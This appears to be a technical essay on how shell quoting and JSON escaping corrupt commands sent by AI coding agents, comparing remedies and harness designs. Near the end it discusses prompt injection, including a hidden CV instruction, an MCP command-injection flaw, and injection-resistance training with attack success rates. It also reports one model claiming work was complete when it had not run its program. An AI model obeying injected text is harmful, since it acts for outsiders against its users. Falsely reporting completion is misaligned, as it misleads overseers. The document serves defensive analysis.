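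A schema can require `command` to be text, but that doesn't ensure the text is a correct shell command. Li and colleagues inspected six agent systems for QuoteBench, and four of them have the model make a structured call of this kind. In the part of the study that counted silent failures, six models wrote commands both as plain text and through their provider's own shell tool. They passed 95.4% to 99.3% of the tasks with plain text and 85.7% to 98.0% with the tool. Opus-4.8 did 2.6 percentage points better with the tool, and the other five did 0.8 to 10.0 points worse.

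None of these differences was statistically significant, and two reversed when the same commands ran with the macOS utilities. The fields therefore did not reliably affect the quality of the commands inside them, as one would expect if the main difficulty is writing the Bash itself.

The tool call itself can also be malformed. In QuoteBench, 20 of 4,368 replies through the shell tools weren't valid calls. In July 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher found a much higher failure rate in one user's recorded session, where about 20% of Opus 4.8's tool calls failed when the session was continued. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the record halved that rate. Turning on strict tool invocation, which forces the output to fit the schema, eliminated the failures in Ronacher's runs. Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic trained its newer models in a harness that tolerates certain mistakes.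 Strict mode is a good remedy for malformed calls, but it has no effect on a badly quoted command inside a valid call.

### Pasting a command into JSON

A program can make the same mistake with JSON as with a shell. Li and colleagues took the commands that six models had written for the direct path and put each into a JSON field in two ways. In one, a standard library function escaped the command and another decoded it again. In the other, a program pasted the command between the quotation marks unchanged. The figures are tasks passed out of 56:

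| Model | Direct path | JSON, escaped | JSON, pasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 53 | 53 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 56 | 19 |
| Opus-5 | 54 | 54 | 22 |
| Opus-4.8 | 51 | 51 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 48 | 19 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 44 | 44 | 8 |

Pasting caused a loss of between 51.8 and 66.1 points, while escaping caused none. The loss from pasting was close to that from the unescaped `bash -c` wrapper because JSON and double-quoted shell text share two special characters, the double quote and the backslash.

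The two kinds of damage would look different to an agent, though. The inner shell often ran a damaged command and returned success, whereas many of the pasted commands were not valid JSON and never reached a shell. `echo "hello world"` is one example. Some damage would still be silent, as with the `\n` in `C:\new`:

```
{"command": "grep -c '\bcat\b' notes.txt"}
```

In `grep`, `\b` means the edge of a word, so `grep -c '\bcat\b'` should count the lines that contain the word "cat". But `\b` is also valid JSON for a backspace character. If an agent puts this command in a JSON string unchanged, decoding turns each `\b` into a backspace, so `grep` looks for "cat" between two backspaces and reports zero lines.

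Few harnesses should have this fault, because nearly every programming language comes with a function that writes correct JSON. It is more likely in a shell script that builds JSON by joining strings.

### Typed operations in a small pilot

Typed operations did worse than shell commands when Li and colleagues tested two models on 18 unpublished tasks from the six QuoteBench families best suited to the comparison. The models passed 25 of 36 attempts with typed operations and 35 of 36 with ordinary Bash commands. They also passed 35 of 36 when Bash ran the commands from a temporary file. If the trouble lay in the shell text, typed operations should have done better.

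Of the 11 failures, ten left the wrong files or data behind and one stopped with an error. The most common cause had nothing to do with escaping. QuoteBench's instructions put double angle brackets around any text that the model must reproduce exactly, and the models copied the brackets into the field along with the text. For the `out.txt` task described earlier, such a call might look like this:

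```
{"path": "out.txt",
 "content": "⟨⟨back\\slash and `date` here\n'single' \"double\" $(pwd) 100%⟩⟩\n"}
```

A tool call can have correct JSON escaping and still produce the wrong file. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, this isn't a changed call, because the tool writes exactly what the model sent.

It isn't clear why the brackets caused so much more trouble here than in Bash, given that all the prompts explained what they meant. Perhaps a model has to work out where the text begins and ends when it writes a quoted shell string, but tends to copy the whole passage when it fills in a field. If so, marking the text differently might remove most of the failures. But real instructions contain similar marks, and someone who asks an agent to name a file "notes" rarely wants the quotation marks in the name.

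Li and colleagues call the pilot exploratory. It covered two models and 18 tasks. The prompt for typed operations asked the models to preserve every character, including trailing line breaks, and this mild coaching should have helped the typed calls if it had any effect. The pilot also compared typed calls with shell commands sent over an intact path. A typed call that bypasses the unescaped wrapper could easily do better than Bash commands that go through it, even with the brackets.

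Yang and colleagues got the opposite result with their chains, which are questions that take several tool calls to answer. Three Qwen models answered 6 to 26 fewer of the 135 chains when they wrote shell commands than when they sent the values as JSON, even though the shell path changed none of their calls. Hermes-3 did equally well both ways. The models in that study were weaker at writing shell commands than those in QuoteBench, so they had more to gain from avoiding them. The chains also often pass on a value that an earlier tool returned, which makes it easier to tell where the text ends. The two results suggest that typed calls help models that write poor shell commands, but that a strong model gains little from them when the shell path leaves its commands unchanged. Neither study was designed to test this.

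### Flags or a JSON payload

Many agents use services through command-line programs, which traditionally take their input as *flags*, such as `--region us-east-1`. In March 2026, Poehnelt, in *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*, recommended that such programs also accept one flag containing a whole JSON object. Poehnelt had built a program for Google Workspace on this principle, and gave these reasons:

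- Flags form a flat list, while many services expect nested data. A spreadsheet contains sheets, and each sheet has its own grid settings.
- The JSON can match the service's own interface exactly, so neither the model nor the program has to translate.
- The program can print the schema of any operation on request, which saves the model from reading long documentation that may be out of date.

Poehnelt offered no measurements, but Microsoft's *Don't rewrite your CLI for agents* (Waldek Mastykarz, July 2026) did. It used `podctl`, a program invented for the test, which sets up a group of online services. The task had two services and more than 30 values, nested up to three levels deep. One version of the program accepted only flags and the other only a JSON payload, and both checked their input with the same code. Because no model had seen `podctl` before, each had to learn it from its help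 text and, in the JSON version, also from a command that printed the schema.

Five models attempted the task five times with each version, using GitHub Copilot on Windows:

| Model | Correct with flags | Correct with JSON | Cost with flags | Cost with JSON | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.05 | $0.54 | 11 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | $0.01 | $0.08 | 10 |
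| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.05 | $0.47 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | $0.03 | $0.23 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.08 | $0.32 | 4 |

The costs are per task, and the ratios come from unrounded figures. Most of the extra cost came from retries. After each rejection the model reasoned about the error and tried another workaround, so it produced 7 to 14 times as much output as with flags. In three of its five JSON runs, Haiku 4.5 wrote correct JSON but never got it past the shell. It tried encoding the payload, piping it from a file, using PowerShell's multi-line strings and calling `cmd.exe`.

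These failures fit the PowerShell behaviour described earlier, in which version 5.1 strips the quotation marks from a JSON argument. Microsoft doesn't give the PowerShell version, so the exact cause is uncertain. But a second test also points to the shell. Sonnet 4.6 repeated the task on a Mac, where Copilot uses Bash, and the JSON version cost only 1.5 times as much as flags. With flags at 7 cents, that puts JSON at about 10 cents on Bash, compared with 47 on PowerShell, a reduction of over 90% in the extra cost of using JSON.

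Microsoft attributes this difference entirely to how the two shells handle quoted JSON. That probably explains most of it, though the operating system changed too, and models may be better at Bash. The article's broader explanation, that flags help because they constrain what a model can write, has less support. Sonnet 4.6 was always correct with either kind of input on both systems, and Haiku's failures happened after it had written correct JSON. Running Haiku on Bash would have been a better test, but the article reports Bash results only for Sonnet 4.6.

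The choice of task also favoured flags. Values such as `grpc`, `250m` and `/healthz` contain no spaces or quotation marks, so the published command with flags would need no quoting. Written as JSON, the same data contains more than 150 quotation marks, because JSON puts them around every name and text value, and this makes harmless data hard to pass through a shell. If the task had included a description such as `Replace "$HOME" with C:\new`, the flags would have needed careful quoting too, and their advantage might have shrunk.

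One result counts against Poehnelt's first reason. `podctl` represented the two services by repeating `--service-name`, with each later flag applying to the most recent name. All 25 runs with flags were correct, even though this format looks easy to get wrong. However, `podctl` is only one invented program, and deeper nesting could be harder.

Both versions sent the payload through the shell, and the JSON was always a command-line argument, so the experiment compares two ways of writing shell text and can't show whether JSON itself is a bad format for agents. If `podctl` had accepted a file's name instead, an agent with a structured file-writing tool could have put the JSON in that file, and the shell command would have contained the file's name instead of the JSON. A tool on an MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol) could have taken the values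 as fields, with no shell command.

Poehnelt also recommends such a server, because it avoids shell escaping, and advises keeping the flags for people. So the practical disagreement is fairly narrow. Microsoft doesn't object to an optional JSON flag, and its results are a good reason not to make command-line JSON the only choice, especially on Windows.

### Code inside JSON

Escaping also affects the model before any program reads its output. To put code in a JSON field, a model has to write each line break as `\n` and escape every quotation mark and backslash while it is still working out what the code should do. For example, the Python line `print("C:\\new")` becomes:

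```
"print(\"C:\\\\new\")"
```

The developers of Aider noticed a cost early on. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that complicated output formats led to worse code and to more mistakes in the format itself. Aider therefore decided against function calls for its edits. In August 2024 its creator, Paul Gauthier, repeated the comparison with four newer models, and Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, reported the results. Each is the average share of programming tasks passed over five runs:

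| Model | Code in Markdown | Code in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.8% | 57.6% |

Markdown puts a line of backquotes before and after a block of code, and the code needs no escaping. The August version of GPT-4o also had a strict mode that guaranteed output matching the schema, and it scored 56.9% in that mode. Gauthier's advice to avoid JSON was reasonable at the time. All four models are now more than two years old, and the gap varied so much between them that it is weak evidence about current ones.

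Providers have since made the JSON wrapper optional. Microsoft's *Unlocking GPT-5’s Freeform Tool Calling* (2025) describes how GPT-5 can send a Python script, an SQL query or a configuration file to a tool as raw text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide, documents such *custom tools* alongside the ones with a JSON schema. Another Microsoft article shows what the structured version of an SQL call looks like:

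```
"arguments": "{\"query\":\"SELECT ...\"}"
```

Here one JSON text is inside another, so by the formula in the first section, a double quote within the query would need three backslashes before it. Software writes the outer layer, so the model writes only one. In a free-form call, the model writes only `SELECT ...`.

A free-form call removes one layer of escaping for the model, but the query or script must still follow the rules of the program that reads it. The call also has no fields. This suits a tool that takes a single text, but a tool that needs a file name and the file's new contents must define its own rule for separating them, and the model must follow that rule.

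A more ambitious approach gives the agent operations on code instead of on text. Most coding agents edit a file by supplying the old passage and a replacement. The old passage has to match the file exactly and occur only once, so a model that gets one space or backslash wrong receives an error. Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT*, let the agent refer to a function or class by name, as in `file.py::ClassName::method`. An edit then works like this:

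1. The tool parses the file into a syntax tree, which groups the code into classes, functions and statements.
2. It finds the part with the given name, or returns an error if there is none.
3. It adjusts the indentation of the new code and inserts it, puts it in place of the old part, or deletes that part.
4. It checks the syntax of the result and saves the file only if it finds no errors.

Kim and colleagues tested this on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python projects. Four of the six models solved between 1.2 and 5.0 percentage points more problems than with text editing, while the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, solved 0.2 points fewer. GPT-5-nano went from solving 19.6% of the problems to 40.4%, and the number it finished without changing any code fell from 233 to 36. The three strongest models made 76% to 88% fewer failed edits per problem.

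Only part of this comes from the editing tool. The system also has a tool that reads code by name. When Kim and colleagues removed one tool at a time, GPT-5-mini lost 5.2 points without the reading tool and 1.4 without the editing tool. The first figure may be too high, because an agent with mismatched tools seemed to search less coherently than one with a matching pair. Still, exact matching probably caused less of the original difficulty than finding the right code did.

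The new code still passes through an MCP server as a text field. The syntax check would catch a lost quotation mark that leaves a string open, giving the agent an error it can act on instead of a silent fault. It wouldn't catch a lost backslash in `"C:\\new"`, because the result is still valid Python.

### Typed in front, a shell behind

An agent that calls a tool through an MCP server sends named fields and gets a result back. It doesn't see how the server carries out the operation. Yang and colleagues sent 20 difficult texts to 22 such servers, 18 of which execute commands, and ten servers changed at least one text. They give details for 16 of them:

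| The server passes the text to | Servers that changed a text on Windows | On Linux |
|---|---|---|
| A shell, as one string | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| A program, as an argument array or a file | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Git, as a commit message | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Its own functions, as JSON values | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Five of the other six servers type their commands into a terminal, and four of the six servers changed a text. The sample is small and the texts were chosen to cause trouble, so ten in 22 isn't an estimate of the rate for MCP servers in general. But the pattern on Windows matches that of the harnesses. A server that builds a command string passes on the faults of the shell it starts, even if the agent separated the fields correctly.

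Servers that use no shell can also change a value. Yang and colleagues describe three cases:

- A server that fetches web pages turned a backslash in an address into a slash.
- A server for SQLite databases described a table that doesn't exist when the real table's name needed quoting. Such a tool has to do this quoting itself, because a table name can't be a parameter.
- On Windows, a file server that received the name `a:b` wrote to a hidden part of the file `a`, because a colon in a Windows file name has that meaning.

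In each case the server reported success, and the tool's description didn't mention the change. (The table counts only one server of this kind on each system, so some of these examples may come from inputs outside the 20 texts.)

Typed values are often inserted into web addresses, which have their own escaping rules. A percent sign followed by two characters stands for a special character, so `%20` means a space. Poehnelt reports that agents routinely apply this encoding themselves, and a program that encodes the value again turns `%20` into `%2520`. Agents also add a question mark and extra settings to a file's identifier, and the service treats the added text as part of the request. Poehnelt's program rejects any identifier that contains a percent sign, a question mark or a hash sign. This works for identifiers, which never need those characters, but the same rule would wrongly reject some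 document titles.

The most serious kind of hidden string is one that an outsider can influence. OSV's *figma-developer-mcp vulnerable to command injection in get_figma_data tool* (2025) describes such a flaw in an MCP server that gives coding agents access to files in Figma, a design program. The tool takes a file's key as a text field. The server put the key into a web address and requested it with an ordinary function. If that request failed, the server retried with `curl`, a command-line program for fetching web addresses, by building a shell command as one string. Only double quotes protected the address, so a harmful key could make the server run other commands. Text that the agent had read elsewhere could lead it to send such a key.

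The flaw, CVE-2025-53967, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting figma-developer-mcp package, versions <0.6.3* (2025) estimates a 0.01% chance that attackers will exploit it. An ordinary test would have missed the shell command, because the server used it only after an error.

Version 0.6.3 starts `curl` with an argument array instead of through a shell, and it validates the input. The array keeps the key away from the shell, but validation is still needed because a key containing a slash or question mark could change the URL that `curl` requests.

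## The remedies compared

The repaired Figma server needed both an argument array and validation. Most remedies in the earlier sections are similarly narrow, because each deals with only one parser and a call may go through several. The table lists a remedy as removing a parse if the parser no longer reads the text at all.

| Remedy | Parse it removes | Who must apply it | What it leaves open | Best evidence |
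|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping at the boundary | None | The program that inserts the text | Any parser it wasn't written for | Restored the direct result for all 448 QuoteBench commands |
| Argument array | The shell's | The program that starts the target | Leading dashes, programs that rejoin arguments, Windows command lines | All 4,012 developers' calls on Linux reached Bash intact as one argument |
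| Parameterised query or typed API | The database's parse of values, or the shell's | The developer of the application or tool | Table names, hidden shells, wrong text in a field | PostgreSQL's 2025 escaping flaw didn't affect parameters; results for typed calls conflict |
| Constant template | The search for directives in a value | The programmer who writes the call | Later steps that parse the finished text | The wu-ftpd flaw, with Log4j as the counterexample |
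| File or standard input | The wrapper's | The harness, or an agent that can write files | The hand-over from the shell to the target | All 448 QuoteBench commands, but none of 48 hand-over losses in the field study |
| Telling the model about the path | None | Whoever describes the tool, then the model | Weak models, wrong or incomplete descriptions | Gains of 30 to 61 points for six of eight models |
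| Retry with feedback | None | The harness and the model | Silent changes | Agents recovered 162 of 306 failures that the path had caused |
| Refusal | None, but the call doesn't run | The harness | The task isn't done | IntAct refused all 13 injected faults that it couldn't repair |
| Confirming destructive commands | None | The harness and the user | Correct commands that change after approval | Incident reports only |

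Developers have to apply most of these remedies because, as Anthropic's *bash tool* explains, their software runs the command. A model can add backslashes to a command, but if a tool accepts only a string, the model can't make the harness use an argument array.

Users can apply some remedies without the developer's help. Yang and colleagues released a version of IntAct that a user places ahead of PowerShell in the list of folders that Windows searches for programs. The harness then starts IntAct, which corrects the script and passes it to PowerShell. With four harnesses, all 20 difficult texts arrived as written, compared with 18 without IntAct. The program adds about 0.4 seconds to each call, a noticeable delay for an agent that issues hundreds of commands.

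### Protecting the text or moving it

Escaping protects text from being misread by the next parser. Telling the model which parsers its text will pass through relies on the same protection, but the model has to write the escapes. In both cases the parser still reads every character, so the escapes must match its rules exactly. Argument arrays, parameters, constant templates and files instead pass the text along without a parser interpreting it. A programmer can put a file path into an array without knowing the shell's quoting rules, but needs to know whether a later program will join the array back into a string.

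Yang and colleagues favour moving the text because they think extra quotes and escapes only shift the damage to the next parse. In their fault-injection test, adding new quotes around every argument, regardless of where the fault was, restored only 3 of 30 damaged calls. This is good evidence against escaping without knowing which parser needs it, but not against escaping at the right place, which worked for every command in QuoteBench.

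IntAct itself depends on escaping at one hop. When Windows PowerShell 5.1 starts another program, it always builds a single command line, so IntAct has no other way to deliver the arguments. It rewrites each constant argument s by this rule:

- If s is empty, write `""`.
- If s contains white space, write `"` esc(s) β(s) `"`.
- Otherwise, write esc(s).

Here esc(s) puts a backslash before every double quote and doubles any backslashes directly in front of that quote, and β(s) repeats the backslashes at the end of s. For example:

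| Argument | On the command line |
|---|---|
| `print("hi")` | `print(\"hi\")` |
| `C:\old files\` | `"C:\old files\\"` |

In the second row, PowerShell adds the outer quotation marks itself. Without the extra backslash, the program would read `\"` as a literal quotation mark and join this argument to the next one.

Some calls need both methods, and then the order matters. Suppose an agent runs `python -c 'print("hi")'` on the appended launch, where the harness's wrapper and PowerShell's hand-over can each remove quotation marks:

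1. IntAct escapes the argument for Python's runtime, which gives `print(\"hi\")`.
2. It encodes the whole script, and the wrapper passes the result on unchanged.
3. PowerShell decodes the script and puts the argument on Python's command line.
4. Python's runtime removes the backslashes and recovers `print("hi")`.

IntAct has to write the escapes for the last parser first, because encoding the script leaves no quotation marks to escape.

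### Why a temporary script worked in only one study

In QuoteBench, using a temporary file undid all the damage from the extra parser. In Yang and colleagues' Windows tests, it recovered all 20 losses in Claude Code's Bash wrapper, none of the 48 in PowerShell's hand-over, and 31 of the 69 on the appended launch, where both steps can do damage.

Differences between the models can't explain this, because both studies replayed commands that models had already written. The operating system doesn't explain it either, since the 20 recovered losses were also on Windows. The shell alone doesn't seem to be the explanation. QuoteBench used Bash and all 48 unrecovered losses involved PowerShell, but using the file also recovered 31 PowerShell cases in which only the wrapper needed repair.

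The hop accounts for all of these results. Suppose the temporary file contains this command, which is correct in both Bash and PowerShell:

```
git commit -m 'Replace "$HOME" with C:\new'
```

Either shell reads the command correctly from the file, because the command hasn't passed through a wrapper. On Linux, Bash then passes Git an argument array, and nothing parses the message again. PowerShell 5.1 puts the message on a command line, where its inner quotation marks are lost. The file therefore protects the command only until the shell has read it, although nothing in QuoteBench went wrong after that point.

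The results with live agents fit this explanation closely. Yang and colleagues gave three older models 201 paired tasks and 405 chains on two PowerShell launches. The one-argument launch delivers the script intact and damages only the hand-over, while the appended launch damages both:

| Launch | Paired tasks, no remedy | With a file | Chains, no remedy | With a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 104 | 103 | 35 | 39 |
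| Appended | 26 | 103 | 9 | 39 |

With the file, the two launches gave the same scores. This is expected if the file removes the wrapper's damage and leaves the hand-over unchanged, because the two paths are then equivalent.

A file or standard input can also protect text from the hand-over, but only if the target program reads the text from there. The Codex tool descriptions that iceweasel-oai updated in March 2026 include an example for PowerShell:

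```
@'
print('Hello, world!')
'@ | python -
```

PowerShell treats everything between `@'` and `'@` as literal text and sends it to Python's standard input. Because the Python code is not passed as a command-line argument, its quotation marks can't be removed in argument passing. PowerShell and Python still have to agree on the character encoding. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's PowerShell tool encodes text piped to another program as UTF-8. Many programs accept some of their input this way, but some values, such as a Git branch name, usually have to be arguments.

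### Why disclosure helped most models and hurt one

Telling the models about the extra parser raised six of the eight scores in QuoteBench, most of them by more than 50 points. In the field study, the three older models gained little from a description of the path and did worse on one launch. Yang and colleagues also tried giving the models more detailed feedback and letting them retry:

| Paired tasks passed | No remedy | Path described | Detailed feedback | Up to ten tries |
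|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell, one argument (201) | 104 | 85 | 101 | 148 |
| PowerShell, appended (201) | 26 | 25 | 23 | 50 |
| Claude Code's Bash on Windows (201) | 109 | 112 | 104 | 131 |
| Bash on Linux, typed (90) | 74 | 79 | 79 | 86 |

Most of the drop from 104 to 85 came from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which fell from 50 tasks to 36. In all 15 pairs that involved a regular expression, this model joined its commands with `&&`, which PowerShell 5.1 rejects. It failed all 15 and then reported the work complete without having run its program. These failures are about as numerous as the tasks the model lost, and they came from using another shell's syntax, not from quoting.

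The shell best explains the loss of 14 tasks, because weakness alone might keep the models from gaining but wouldn't make them do worse. With a description, the same three models did slightly better on both Bash launches, by 3 and 5 tasks, although gains that small could be chance. The models' weakness better explains why they gained so little there. In QuoteBench, the two weakest models in the main comparison didn't improve either, even though they were writing for Bash and the prompt described the wrapper exactly.

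The hop probably also made the job harder. In QuoteBench, both parsers follow Bash's rules, so a model can apply one set of rules twice. With the one-argument launch, a model must write a script for PowerShell and then escape the arguments for the target program, which uses a different escape character. The results don't separate this difficulty from the effect of the shell, because no test combined PowerShell's language with an intact hand-over and a description of the path.

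The prompts differed too. Li and colleagues changed only the sentence about how the reply would run. Yang and colleagues replaced the sentence that named the shell with the description. Losing that sentence could have caused part of any harm, so their result is weak evidence against adding information about the path without removing anything.

Nobody has yet run the most useful comparison, which would give a strong current model an accurate description of a faulty PowerShell path. The closest evidence is Microsoft's test of command-line JSON on Windows, where three of the five models passed the JSON successfully in every run. However, the models in that test had error messages to learn from, and a silent change doesn't produce any.

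A good description also has to cover the shell's language. Docker's *Shell Tool*, the documentation for a tool that gives agents a shell, shows the description the model receives on a machine with PowerShell 5.1. It names the shell, warns that `&&` is a parse error and lists replacements for common Unix commands. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made the mistake this warning covers. But the sample description doesn't mention lost quotation marks, and Docker gives no figures on how much the description helps.

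### Retrying, refusing and asking

Detailed feedback made almost no difference on the paired tasks. It gave the model the command, status, exit code, output and any error, but after a silent change all of these can look normal. Docker's tool adds a hint to the output when a command fails with a known shell syntax error, such as using `&&` in PowerShell 5.1. That should save some retries, but only when the command produces an error.

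Repeated attempts helped more. Yang and colleagues used Reflexion, in which a model reflects on a failed attempt before trying again. The model learned whether it had failed from the checker that scored the task, which an agent at work rarely has. Even with this help, ten tries on the appended launch achieved only 11.4% to 55.0% of the gain IntAct made with a single try, and needed between 463 and 1,180 retries for each combination of model and task set. Retrying worked better alongside a repair than in place of one. With the path repaired and the same ten tries, the models passed 181 of the 201 paired tasks on that launch, compared with 50 without the repair.

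Refusal prevents the wrong action but leaves the task undone. On Qwen Code's `cmd.exe` launch, IntAct refused 54 multi-line calls, although only 41 calls had changed without it, so it blocked at least 13 that would have run correctly. If the refusal explains what didn't run, an agent can work around it, for instance by saving the program in a file. On the developers' three launches, IntAct would have refused none of the 47,119 recorded calls, because it had a way to deliver each one.

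Some harnesses also block commands based on what the commands do. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) rejects `rm -rf`, `sudo` and `git push` by default, runs a short list of read-only commands without asking, and sends everything else for approval. Docker sorts commands into safe, destructive and unknown, and the user chooses what happens to each group. Its "balanced" mode runs safe commands and requires approval for the rest, while its "restricted" mode blocks the rest, which suits an agent running unattended. Docker never treats several commands joined together as safe.

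A filter that reads a command before the shell rewrites it may check a different command from the one that runs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends skipping approval only when the filter reads every character exactly as the shell will. The harness it describes doesn't yet meet this standard.

A typed operation avoids part of this difficulty, because software can check its name and fields. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks for approval before calling an app or MCP tool that is marked as destructive. It doesn't have to find a deletion inside a command string, but it relies on the tool's developer having added the mark. If the tool then starts a shell, the user has approved only the fields, and the shell can still change what happens.

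### What six harnesses did

Li and colleagues inspected fixed versions of six public agent systems, so their survey describes particular versions of the source code and not necessarily what runs today:

| System | What the model wrote | What the harness did with it | Nearest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | A command in a field | Gave it to a new shell as one argument | Argument array |
| SWE-agent | A plain command | Sent it to a Bash session that stays open | None |
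| LangChain | A command in a field | Wrote it to a shell's standard input | Standard input |
| Terminal-Bench | A plain command or keystrokes | Typed it into an interactive shell | None |
| OpenHands | A command in a field | Split it into arguments and started the program without a shell | Argument array |
| AutoGen | Code in a field | Saved it in a file and started that file with an argument array | File and argument array |

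None of the six pasted the command between double quotes, which is the fault QuoteBench measures. That fault is more likely to come from a later program that the harness doesn't control.

Four of the systems use structured calls, but that doesn't determine how well the command is protected, since Codex and LangChain still passed the command to a shell. AutoGen protected more by putting the code in a file, so only the file's name had to be passed intact as an argument.

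The conflicting findings about OpenHands suggest that the survey may not cover every way these systems run commands. A developer who checks only one of the ways a harness runs commands could miss a fault in another.

### What current harnesses do

The way Claude Code runs commands on Windows has changed since most of the sessions in the field study. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the PowerShell tool is on by default for users who sign in with a Claude or Console account, even if Git Bash is installed, and Claude then uses PowerShell as its main shell. As a result, many commands no longer go through the faulty Git Bash wrapper.

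But it also sends more commands through PowerShell's hand-over. Claude Code uses PowerShell 7 or later if it finds it, and otherwise uses 5.1, which comes with Windows. Installing version 7.3 or later, which preserves quotation marks for most programs, is therefore a simple remedy for users.

Claude Code also has separate tools for writing and editing files. The editing tool takes the old text and the new text as fields, so an agent can change a line full of quotation marks without putting it in a shell command. An extra backslash in the old text makes the edit fail with an error, but one in the new text goes into the file, because the tool can't detect that it's a mistake.

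OpenAI's March descriptions of the Codex tools show how an argument array can still lead to a shell. One Windows tool takes an array, but its description advises starting most calls like this:

```
["powershell.exe", "-Command", "Get-ChildItem -Force"]
```

Windows uses the array to start PowerShell, which then parses the last item as a script. The model has to follow PowerShell's rules inside that item, just as it would if the tool took a single string. The array would protect the separate arguments better if the agent named the target program directly, although Windows would still join them into one command line.

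Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, passes commands to `bash -c` on Linux and macOS. For Windows, Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* lists the launch command as `powershell.exe -NoProfile -Command`. `powershell.exe` is normally version 5.1, so the older way of passing arguments to programs still applies.

Another version of Google's documentation gives `cmd.exe /c` for Windows instead, which would cut off any multi-line program. If someone described the path for one version and didn't update the description after the launch command changed, the model would escape its commands for the wrong shell.

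## Where the comparison with escaping bugs stops

A command escaped for the wrong shell fails predictably, because each shell has fixed rules. A language model has no fixed rules for deciding which parts of the text it reads are instructions, and that text can include the user's request, tool output and notes from other agents. This limits how much escaping bugs can explain about agents.

### A reader without a grammar

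Escaping depends on a simple property. For a parser p, a programmer needs a function e such that

p(e(s)) = s

for every text s that the parser can carry. `shlex.quote` is such a function for a POSIX shell, and IntAct supplies one for PowerShell 5.1's hand-over. Where none exists, the parser's rules at least make that clear, so a program can refuse the text.

Nobody has an escaping function for a language model. A shell's quotation marks work the same way throughout a session, but how a model treats a sentence depends on everything else in its input, so an instruction can work at one point and have no effect later. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests that checked at intervals whether models still followed standing instructions. Qwen 3.5 397B obeyed one prohibition 60% of the time at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25. Over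 the same turns, it always included a required incident number and obeyed four other prohibitions at least 90% of the time.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

The closest thing to an escaping bug at this layer is *prompt injection*, in which an outsider puts instructions into text that the model should treat as data. For example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. As in SQL injection, the developer has joined trusted instructions and an outsider's text into one string.

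The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against this comparison in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a database separates instructions from data, so a parameterised query can keep a value from becoming an instruction. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. It has no separate place for data, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

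Su and Wassermann's definition of SQL injection has the same problem, because it identifies an attack by where the input falls in the query's parse tree, and a prompt has no parse tree. A security researcher's CV might quote the same sentence that an attacker would hide in a CV, and no grammar can distinguish the quotation from the attack.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for them. Since designers can't rule out confusion, they should limit the damage with checks outside the model. One simple rule, which David C takes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more access than that person. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would have no tools that a stranger shouldn't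 use.

David C's claim that websites now rarely have SQL injection flaws is too optimistic, since these were still second in MITRE's 2025 list. Parameters are a complete remedy, but evidently some developers don't use them. Still, developers have that option for SQL, and there is no equivalent for prompts.

### Training a model to separate them

Some researchers have tried to build the missing separation into the model. *StruQ* (2024) uses a front end that puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate fields, and trains the model on queries in this format. Reserved tokens mark the fields, and the model learns to follow only the trusted one (*LocalAlign*, 2026). A later method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the injected instruction. Meta-SecAlign applies this to larger models.

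The front end works like an escaping function, because software can remove the reserved tokens from outside text. But nothing forces the model to treat the fields as separate. Researchers also test these defences with false markers that differ from the real tokens but have a similar internal representation, so the model may confuse the two. A parser can't make that mistake because it matches characters exactly.

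Recent tests show that the training helps a lot but doesn't stop every attack. In *CounterSteer* (2026), an automated attacker had six rounds to improve its injections against each defence. Against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, its average success rate was 67.3% without a defence and 16.0% after SecAlign-style training. A prompt sandwich, which changes only the prompt, reduced the rate to 48.9%.

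*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) is less favourable. It groups Meta-SecAlign with defences that did well against a fixed list of attacks but failed more often once the attacker could adapt. The worst failure rate in the group was 50.0%, in a test of only 40 cases that the researchers chose because they were vulnerable. Both papers propose rival defences, so neither is a disinterested test of SecAlign.

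The training doesn't have to make a model less capable. *SecPO* (2026), which presents another training method, reports that a small Llama model averaged 46.9% on six benchmarks before Meta-SecAlign and 47.3% after. However, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that such training can teach a model shortcuts that make it refuse harmless requests.

An escaping function that let through 16% of attacks would be useless by itself, but that rate is one of the better results for a language model. Training is therefore worth having, but this result doesn't contradict David C, who lists training among the ways to make attacks harder.

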